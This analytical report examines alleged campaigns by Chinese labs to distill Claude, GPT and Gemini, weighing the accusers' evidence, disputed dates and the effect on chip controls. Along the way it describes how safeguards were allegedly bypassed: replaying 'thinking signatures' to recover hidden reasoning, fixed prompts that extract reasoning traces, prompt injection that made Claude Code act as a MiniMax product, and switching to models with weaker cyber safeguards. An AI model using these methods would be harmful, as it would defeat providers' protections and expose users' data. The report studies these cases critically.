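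An outside evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 offers some indirect evidence. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers from Brown University, Anthropic's fellowship program and other institutions compared Kimi with GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 in April 2026. Kimi was about as capable as the two American models in areas with both peaceful and harmful uses, but it refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

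One would expect this result if a student model picks up its teacher's abilities but not its refusals, or if Moonshot built a strong model by itself and put less work into safety training. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, but the evaluation did not measure how much of Kimi's ability came from them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train the same base model with and without a teacher's answers and compare how often each version refuses.

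A lab can also add its own safeguards, as DeepSeek did for R1, but they may not last once the lab releases the model's parameters. DeepSeek noted that people who run an open model on their own computers don't have the external risk-control system, and it advised developers to add a comparable one.

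## The documented campaigns and the evidence for them

The public accusations began soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that R1 had learned partly from ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. OpenAI published no data at the time.

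OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the House committee on China on February 12, 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), the company said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically. API customers routinely write such code, so the hidden source is stronger evidence. OpenAI traced most such activity to China and some to Russia, and said the activity continued despite efforts to stop it.

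The Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own report the same day. It described one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to write its reasoning in the same language as the user's question. Google inferred that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems had spotted the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning traces. Google named no company and attributed such attacks to researchers and private firms around the world.

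On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already finished and write it out step by step. Other prompts asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thought DeepSeek would use to train its models to avoid such subjects.

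In a memo reported on April 23, White House technology policy chief Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. He also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as providers got better at detecting extraction, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Anthropic made its next accusation in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Reuters obtained the letter two weeks later. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that in the letter Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba and called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

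In September, Anthropic raised its count for Alibaba to more than 151 million and accused seven labs in all. It said Alibaba had added to each request a fixed prompt that made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering. Alibaba then allegedly used the transcripts to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory, which accused six companies, including StepFun, a Shanghai developer that Anthropic had not named.

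| Accuser and date | Accused | Period of activity | Exchanges | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, early 2025 | DeepSeek | Before R1's release | No count | ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | DeepSeek | The year after R1's release | No count | OpenAI's models |
| Google, February 2026 | Nobody named | 2025 | Over 100,000 prompts | Gemini's reasoning |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
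| | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision |
| | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
| | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces, mostly from Opus |
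| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces from Opus |
| | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading, cyber skills |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions |
| | SenseTime, MiniMax | Not stated | No count | Users' conversations with Claude |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Zhipu | Since late 2024 | "Millions" | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |

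Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba overlap from May 1 to June 5, so their combined total is between 151 million and 180 million exchanges. The February figures all predate the September ones, so the two disclosures can be added. They total about 206 million exchanges if Anthropic counted none of them under two labs. SCSP gave a much lower total of 44.8 million in October because it added only the February and June figures.

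Alibaba's traffic may also have risen sharply over the summer. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If Alibaba kept to that rate until June 5, the other 128 million exchanges took place over the next 56 days, at about 2.3 million a day. Either the traffic more than tripled, or Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed. If the traffic did triple, Anthropic's countermeasures had done little to slow it.

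An exchange is also not the same as a training example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning traces that Zhipu had already collected.

### MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

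Each API request specifies a model, so an operator can switch a large share of the traffic to a new one by editing one setting. Unrelated programmers would also try a new model quickly, and proxy services have many such customers. The speed of the switch alone therefore doesn't prove that MiniMax was collecting training material. Anthropic also relied on request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and it compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans.

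If Anthropic is right, the lead a developer gains from a new release can start to shrink the next day, because a lab in the middle of training can add the new model's answers to those it has already collected without starting over.

The NSA, CISA and FBI said that MiniMax had used Claude, Gemini and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to improve its M2 model in late 2025. They said MiniMax also used Claude Code to develop its own software, and tried to trick it into acting as if it were a MiniMax product. The agencies called this prompt injection, which means putting text in a model's input that the model will treat as an instruction. The purpose may have been to get answers in which Claude Code called itself a MiniMax product, since those would need less cleaning before MiniMax trained on them.

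### Customers whose requests went to Claude

When Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, it could have been trying to give them better answers or to save its own chips. Anthropic said Moonshot also kept at least some of the exchanges for training and extracted Claude's reasoning from them.

To prevent extraction of Claude's reasoning, the API returns a "thinking signature" instead of the full reasoning trace. The signature is a reference that lets Anthropic's system retrieve the trace if the conversation continues. Moonshot allegedly saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn each one back into the full reasoning. Anthropic could observe this on its own computers because signatures it had issued in one session came back in another. An ordinary product feature would have no obvious reason to do this.

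According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used the same technique but was more selective about whose requests it forwarded. Many programmers use a coding harness, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, which lets a model read files and run commands for them. They can connect these harnesses to a DeepSeek model instead of Claude. DeepSeek allegedly searched incoming requests for text that identified these harnesses, tagged the users, and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. The tagging would have happened on DeepSeek's own servers, and Anthropic did not explain how it found out.

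Some of the customers had a good deal to hide. Anthropic gave these examples:

- A user it believed was affiliated with the Chinese military asked what he thought was Kimi to analyze surveillance footage of one person. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military sites.
- Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police used DeepSeek. Their tool used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.
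- An IT operator who worked with data from an agency of Russia's Ministry of Defense exposed working credentials for a government database.
- An employee of a Chinese technology company asked DeepSeek to analyze internal documents, which included the full specifications and strategic goals of its main AI program.

A Chinese company might choose a Chinese model because it doesn't want its documents on an American company's computers. In these cases the documents allegedly went there anyway, through a proxy service that could also read them. Anthropic then investigated the traffic, published descriptions of it and said it shares intelligence from such investigations with authorities where appropriate. The customers could not have agreed to any of this if they did not know where their requests were going.

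Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers. It thought that DeepSeek had probably not told its own, and that the labs' use of customer data was probably inconsistent with privacy laws and the labs' terms of service. Anthropic has an interest in making its competitors look untrustworthy, but customers could check part of this claim, for instance by looking in their contracts for permission to send data to another provider.

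### Zhipu's search for weaker cyber safeguards

Zhipu allegedly tried to improve the cyber skills of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing it. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers used public records of software vulnerabilities to write "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieves a hidden piece of text. These challenges suit reinforcement learning because software can automatically check whether the player found the right text.

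Zhipu needed a strong model to solve the challenges and first tried Fable, Anthropic's best widely available model, but gave up on it because its cyber safeguards interfered with the work. Zhipu's employees then switched to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and the leading model of another American developer, which Anthropic did not name. They used Opus mainly to grade the other model's answers. Anthropic said they chose these two models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

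The NSA, CISA and FBI said that Zhipu, which they call Z.AI, had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. That could be the same campaign, although neither account makes the connection.

Fable's safeguards appear to have worked, in the sense that Zhipu turned to other models. But Zhipu could still get help from another company's model and from an older one that Anthropic was still selling. If a developer protects only its newest model, the main effect may be that a lab uses a different model and gets somewhat worse answers.

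### How the accusers identified the labs

A provider has to establish that a group of accounts belongs together, that a particular lab controls the accounts, and that the lab is training on the answers. The evidence is usually strongest for the first claim.

Anthropic said the DeepSeek accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, as if software were spreading the work evenly across them. This is good evidence that one operator was running the accounts, but a proxy service with hundreds of unrelated customers would look much the same.

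Anthropic compared network addresses and examined request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, to connect accounts to a lab. It said the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Anthropic did not say which metadata it used, which matters because a matching username would be much weaker evidence than a company email address.

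Even a perfect match would only identify the customer. WIRED found that engineers at Chinese technology companies like to use Claude for ordinary programming, so a Moonshot engineer could have used his account to fix bugs.

The content of the prompts is better evidence of their purpose. Anthropic gave an example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless on its own, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. In September, Anthropic described an unnamed lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Almost nobody who just wanted help with their work would test so many ways to extract a model's reasoning.

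A distinctive prompt can also help with counting requests. If Alibaba added the same text to each request, Anthropic could have searched for that text and counted the matches, even in accounts that also served other customers. Anthropic did not say whether it counted this way.

The timing is more ambiguous. Xiaomi offered free use of its MiMo-V2-Pro model and then extended the offer. Anthropic said most of the requests to Claude began just as the free period was ending, and suggested that Xiaomi had planned the offer to collect material from foreign developers. That is possible, but companies often give away new products to attract users, and Xiaomi could have decided to use the conversations this way only after it had collected them.

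The third step, from collecting answers to training on them, happens inside the lab. Anthropic named the Qwen versions that it believes learned from Claude, but it didn't publish evidence linking the transcripts to their training. It also said that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and that SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic could see much of that work in their requests, so it may have such evidence.

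Outsiders can check release dates, public product plans and Xiaomi's trial offer, but not the traffic. In its case about fake dating apps, Anthropic published web domains and a network address that other investigators could look up. It published nothing similar for the distillation cases, though it said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and authorities. SCSP, which is sympathetic to the accusers, calls the counts "provider-reported allegations" that nobody has independently verified.

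The joint advisory adds some support to Anthropic's account, because it names five of the seven labs that Anthropic accused and also covers OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models. But the two accounts may share much of their evidence. Anthropic passes findings to the government, and Caixin Global reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation.

Others have sometimes overstated the accusations. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three labs of violating "corporate law," but in its February post Anthropic accused them of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House China committee that Google had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks, but in the report he cited, Google named no company.

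### The dates in the joint advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI listed 12 American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the 12 came out after R1 and V3. The table compares the companies' public release dates.

| Period | Teacher models on the list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 (December 26) |
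| January 2025 | | R1 (January 20) |
| February to April 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | V3-0324 (March 24) |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 22) | R1-0528 (May 28) |
| July and August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 (August 21) |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 29) | V3.1-Terminus (September 22), V3.2-Exp (September 29) |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 (December 1) |

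The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI did not use. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Either way, at least eight of the 12 models came out after the original R1.

Later versions could explain most of this, because DeepSeek kept using both names for its updates. The May version of R1 could have been trained on outputs from Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews, but hardly on many from Claude Sonnet 4, which had been out for six days. V3.1 followed Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 by about two weeks, which was enough time for some fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day as V3.2-Exp, so only V3.2 or a later model could have been trained on its outputs.

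This explanation still doesn't fit the agencies' wording. They described R1 as a model released in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about three months after the period they gave. Perhaps they listed every model that DeepSeek had queried over a longer period and attached the list to its two most famous products.

The list offers little support for the allegation in the case of the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. The agencies said DeepSeek wanted reasoning capabilities, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not produce long reasoning traces. GPT-4o was also far worse than R1 at contest math, so R1 can't have learned that skill simply by copying GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model at the end of 2024, is not on the list, and OpenAI hid o1's full traces from customers. DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4o's answers for other parts of R1's training, such as writing and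 general questions.

The advisory has similar problems elsewhere. Moonshot's list of 18 models includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana, a nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to use it. MiniMax allegedly used Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, to improve M2, which had come out in October, though an updated M2.1 followed in December. The agencies may have good evidence for the campaigns, but they compiled the lists too carelessly to establish which models were distilled from which.

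The advisory also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's report on V3 gives that figure for the final training run only, excluding earlier research and experiments, so it is not the full cost of developing the model, whether or not DeepSeek used distilled data.

### Whether Kimi K3 learned from Fable

On July 22, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop its new K3 model, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). The joint advisory repeated the claim in September and said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data.

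Moonshot had little time to do this, because Fable was available for about 20 days at most before Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Anthropic had released Fable only days before the Commerce Department's order of June 12 took it offline, and could offer it again from July 1.

That is too short to build a large model from scratch, but long enough to collect answers and fine-tune a nearly finished one. MiniMax allegedly redirected its traffic within a day, and fine-tuning on a small set of answers is quick. If the accusation is true, Fable probably contributed to the last stages of K3's training, and the rest of the model's ability came from elsewhere.

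Anthropic has not publicly described any such campaign. It wrote in September that only one of the distillation cases in its report involved Fable or the stronger Mythos models, and the Fable case it described was Zhipu's. It said Moonshot had sent most of its forwarded requests to Opus. The government may have another source, such as intercepted communications, or Anthropic may have left the case out. Until one of them publishes more, the K3 charge is among the less well supported.

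### Whether distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development

The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, rather than a mere supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount that a company extracts does not show how much of its progress depends on the extraction.

Even Alibaba's total is small compared with a model's full training data. Its 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens if they averaged 2,000 tokens each. Alibaba said it trained Qwen3, its main model family of 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 120 times as many. This comparison probably understates the importance of distillation, because a small set of good examples late in training can have a large effect, as the s1 team showed with 1,000 examples.

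Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and to research new model designs, neither of which is distillation. That would make Alibaba somewhat dependent on an American model, but in the way that any software company depends on its tools.

In February, Anthropic made the more modest claim that the labs' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but again gave no measurement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's wider AI industry. SCSP acknowledged real gains from Chinese engineering and warned that benchmark scores cannot separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

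There is good evidence that several of these companies put sustained effort into distillation, and they would have little reason to do so if it did not help them. Calling distillation "core", as the agencies do, is a much stronger claim. To support it, they would need records from inside the labs, or experiments that trained the same model with and without the extracted answers.

The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role. They said the campaigns "likely" went on with its awareness, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that awareness is different from direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* said leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice, which goes further than the agencies did in those passages.

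### What the accused companies and China have said

The companies have said very little in public. None of the six answered requests for comment about the advisory, according to The Next Web. In June, Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). This silence does not show that the accusations are true, because a company has good reason to avoid discussing details when it faces possible American sanctions or has just learned what its accuser can see.

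The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memo's accusations "pure slander," according to the PC Gamer article *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. Liu Chang, an embassy spokesman, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

The Chinese government made its fullest reply on July 27, after the accusation about K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson said the American claims had no evidence or legal basis. The ministry argued that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones and that some lead the world. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but did not name any.

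The short interval between releases counts against K3 being mainly a copy of Fable. It is much weaker evidence against K3 having gained from campaigns that lasted for months and targeted older Claude models. A Chinese model that leads the world at one task, such as designing websites, could still have learned other tasks from Claude.

The day after the advisory came out, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including American ones. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The exchange came shortly before planned talks between the two countries (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026), so both governments had reasons to take a firm position.

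Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told the Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" for companies behind it. He made the fair point that distillation is common. The American accusers also call it legitimate, but they object to false identities, hidden access and breach of their terms. The ministry's July statement did not address the fraudulent accounts or the forwarded customer requests.

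### Likeness between models as evidence

People without access to a provider's records often look for signs of copying in the models themselves. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. After DeepSeek updated R1 in 2025, some developers claimed that it had learned from Google's Gemini, according to FDD. One pointed to the words and phrases that the new version tended to use.

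A model's name for itself is poor evidence of distillation. A model produces the text that its training makes most likely, and since 2022 people have posted many conversations online in which an AI introduces itself as ChatGPT. A developer who trains on web pages will collect some of them by accident. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* discusses reports that Claude had identified itself as Qwen, but few people would conclude from them that Anthropic had secretly distilled Alibaba's model.

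Similar style and mistakes are somewhat better evidence, but they also have innocent explanations. Developers can download large collections of other models' answers that users have posted, as the Berkeley researchers did in 2023 to build their imitation models. Developers can also legally train on the output of many open-weight models. Two labs that give their models the same math problems and reward correct answers may end up with similar-looking reasoning.

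Timing could help rule out the web as the source of a shared habit. If a new Claude model has an unusual habit and a rival's model shows the same habit three weeks later, it has had little time to spread across the web. Anyone making this argument would also have to show that the rival's earlier models lacked the habit and that unrelated models had not developed it too.

Mahmood told Congress that a DeepSeek paper described using "external data" to improve R1. That could sound like a confession, but DeepSeek's statement about OpenAI's text was narrower. In material published with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek wrote that some web pages in the training data for V3, the model from which it built R1, contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said V3 might have learned from these answers indirectly, but that it had not deliberately added such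 text in the final phase of pretraining. This could explain why V3 called itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek's explanation does not address Anthropic's later claim that DeepSeek sent Claude 12.1 million requests in two weeks, which DeepSeek would have to answer with its own records.

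## How far distillation makes up for a shortage of chips

If Anthropic's count is right, Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges from Claude in three months. How much that eased Alibaba's chip shortage depends on what it got from the exchanges. A lab can use an API to get training data, help with its research, and computation on the provider's chips.

### What a lab gets through an API

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called distillation "a shortcut to more compute" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A lab with money but not enough chips can pay a model provider by the token to generate its training data. Lambert thought this was far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

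The amount of computation is small, though. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's total is about 300 billion tokens. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but if Claude uses 100 billion parameters for each token, processing that text takes about 6 × 10²² operations. Roughly 75 H200s running at a tenth of their peak speed could do that in three months, or 750 if Claude uses ten times as many parameters. Alibaba could presumably have found 750 chips, but it could not have run Claude on them because it did not have Claude's parameters.

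The training data is worth more because it contains the results of computing that someone else paid for. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites data from the research group Epoch AI suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. A lab that trains on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of the methods that worked without paying for the ones Anthropic tried and dropped, though the lab can't learn from the answers what the successful methods were.

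Distillation also replaces human work. American labs pay experts, through companies such as Scale and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. After visiting most of China's leading labs, Kevin Xu wrote in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that China has no comparable industry. One team had tried Chinese data vendors and found them a waste of time. A lab with all the Blackwell chips it wanted might still distill because it would be short of good data.

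Anthropic said Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and its environments for reinforcement learning (RL). It also listed kernel development among the skills Alibaba targeted. A kernel is a small program that controls how a chip carries out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. If better kernels let a lab use 40 percent of its chips' peak speed instead of 30 percent, 3,000 chips can do the work that previously took 4,000. Anthropic did not say whether Alibaba ran the kernels Claude wrote or only trained Qwen on them, and it gave no figures for any speedup.

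### What Alibaba's exchanges might cost

Suppose the student model has 32 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for each token. Training it on 300 billion tokens of Claude's answers takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training on the answers adds only 2 percent to the compute. The pretraining would take 83 days on 1,000 H200s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, and the training on Claude's answers would take about 40 hours.

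The answers are also cheap. Based on the comparison in Willison (2026), *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 300 billion tokens would cost about $3.6 million if half were input and half output, or roughly $500,000 at the usual discount in the Chinese resale market. Alibaba allegedly used older versions of Opus, whose prices may have been different. At the price Indosat paid for its Jakarta servers, $3.6 million would buy about 80 Blackwell chips.

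The 2,000-token figure may be too low. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he estimated the size of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February.

| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of pretraining | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.3 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 2% | $3.6 million |
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 10% | $18 million |
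| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 25% | $45 million |

The larger figures probably overstate the training compute. A coding agent usually resends the whole conversation at every step, so the same text is counted many times, but a lab would have little reason to train on it more than once. Some exchanges also served other purposes, such as writing software.

Even the lowest total is far more than a lab needs for fine-tuning. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 totaled 6.4 billion tokens. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens for its Olmo 3 model and thought ten times as many would be reasonable.

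### What still takes chips

The estimate above starts with a pretrained student model. A lab can skip pretraining by downloading an open-weight model, but a company that wants its own leading model has to do the pretraining itself.

RL can easily take more computing than training on the teacher's answers. Suppose the same student makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, and each attempt is 20,000 tokens long. Generating those 320 billion tokens takes about 57,000 H200-hours at 10 percent of peak speed, and training on them takes another 43,000 at 40 percent. The total is about 100,000 H200-hours, compared with 40,000 for training on Claude's answers. The lab has to generate the attempts on its own chips because, as Lambert pointed out, another model's attempts can't replace the student's own.

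A lab that uses distillation also needs computing power for experiments. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI found that AI companies spend most of their computing on experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on them than on final training runs. A lab that buys a million good answers still has to find out how to mix them with its other data, because a bad mix can make the model worse.

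Serving users takes chips for as long as people use the model. If the finished student handled a trillion tokens a day, it would perform slightly more operations each day than the whole 40-hour training run required. Moonshot could have saved some chips by forwarding customers' requests to Claude, but the forwarded requests that Anthropic counted came to only about 30,000 a day.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much distillation reduces the compute needed overall. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch asked whether distillation could make up the difference. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers, they did as well on a science test as ordinary models with several times the pretraining compute, and in math they matched models with a hundred or more times as much. Each of these results covers only one subject. Across several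 tests, the Olmo 3 model beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons.

Epoch AI called this evidence patchy and tentatively guessed from it that distillation can make a lab's computing power go several times further, but not ten times. If the true figure is three, a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips would perform as if it had about a third of them.

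### The dispute over chip controls

Some analysts think distillation undoes much of what the chip controls achieve. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that it undercuts the controls "at the software layer" by giving Chinese labs the results of American computing. CNAS adds that once one Chinese lab has trained on Claude's answers and released its model, every other lab can train on that model's answers without needing access to an American one. Both call for action against distillation alongside the chip controls.

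An article in Lawfare is harsher, calling the controls "a cautionary tale" because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while they were in force. But judging the controls requires knowing how far Chinese labs would have got if they could have bought every chip they wanted, and nobody knows that. Writing for the Hudson Institute, David Feith argued that chips are still China's main constraint. He estimated Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with about 6.89 million for its American competitors.

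Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It says that people who do not know about the extraction see Chinese labs advancing quickly and wrongly conclude that the controls have failed. Peter Wildeford and Theo Bearman made a similar point in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, comparing the danger to the Cold War "missile gap", when American officials overestimated the Soviet arsenal. This argument depends on distillation having contributed a lot to Chinese labs' progress, and Wildeford and Bearman acknowledge that its contribution is disputed.

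The estimate above gives little support to Anthropic's other claim, that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips. The provider's chips generate the answers, and a lab could train on all the answers Alibaba extracted in under two days with 1,000 licensed H200s. The argument is much stronger for the rest of the process, since a lab that wants to turn those answers into a competitive model needs many chips for RL, experiments and serving users.

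Other researchers think both groups overrate distillation. Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that a teacher's answers mostly give a model a starting point for RL, which produces the big improvements. DeepSeek had shown with an early version of R1 that a model could learn to reason by RL without such examples, though less efficiently. Millidge thinks the hard parts of RL are building varied tasks that a model can't cheat at and grading the attempts reliably, and that a lab has to work these out for itself.

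Millidge wrote this in June 2026, before Anthropic reported that Alibaba had used Claude for RL environments and that Zhipu had used it for tasks, tests and grading. If Anthropic is right, the labs were getting help with some of the problems that Millidge considered the bottleneck. Lambert doubted that such grading mattered much. He wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that there were very few samples and that Chinese labs could not afford to use a model like Fable as a teacher throughout RL.

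Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation clearly helps Chinese labs but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She also called Chinese scientists "genuinely innovative." When she testified in April, Anthropic had disclosed 16 million exchanges. The total is now over 200 million, which shows more effort by the labs but not necessarily more benefit.

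Xu expected that cutting off distillation would be only a temporary setback, and mostly for independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. He thought labs inside big technology companies needed distillation less because they had their own users' data. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of those big companies, of the largest distillation campaign. If the accusation is right, either Alibaba's user data was not enough or Claude's answers were cheap enough to be worth collecting anyway.

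The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend on distillation. Moonshot released the model in October, after Anthropic had strengthened its defenses, and had credited the previous version's gains to its own new designs. But Anthropic says Moonshot had collected more than 23 million exchanges by the end of July, which it could still have been using in October.

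Someone can think distillation matters only modestly and still support the chip controls. Lambert does not think distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs, and he considers it almost impossible to stop. He wrote that restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In April 2026, Newsday cited a Stanford report that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed." Most other measurements show a gap of several months.

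SCSP measured the American lead using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. Its figures are approximate because it read them from a chart. The lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then rose to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

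Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in, since the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it leaves out Chinese companies' closed models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points in the first part of 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

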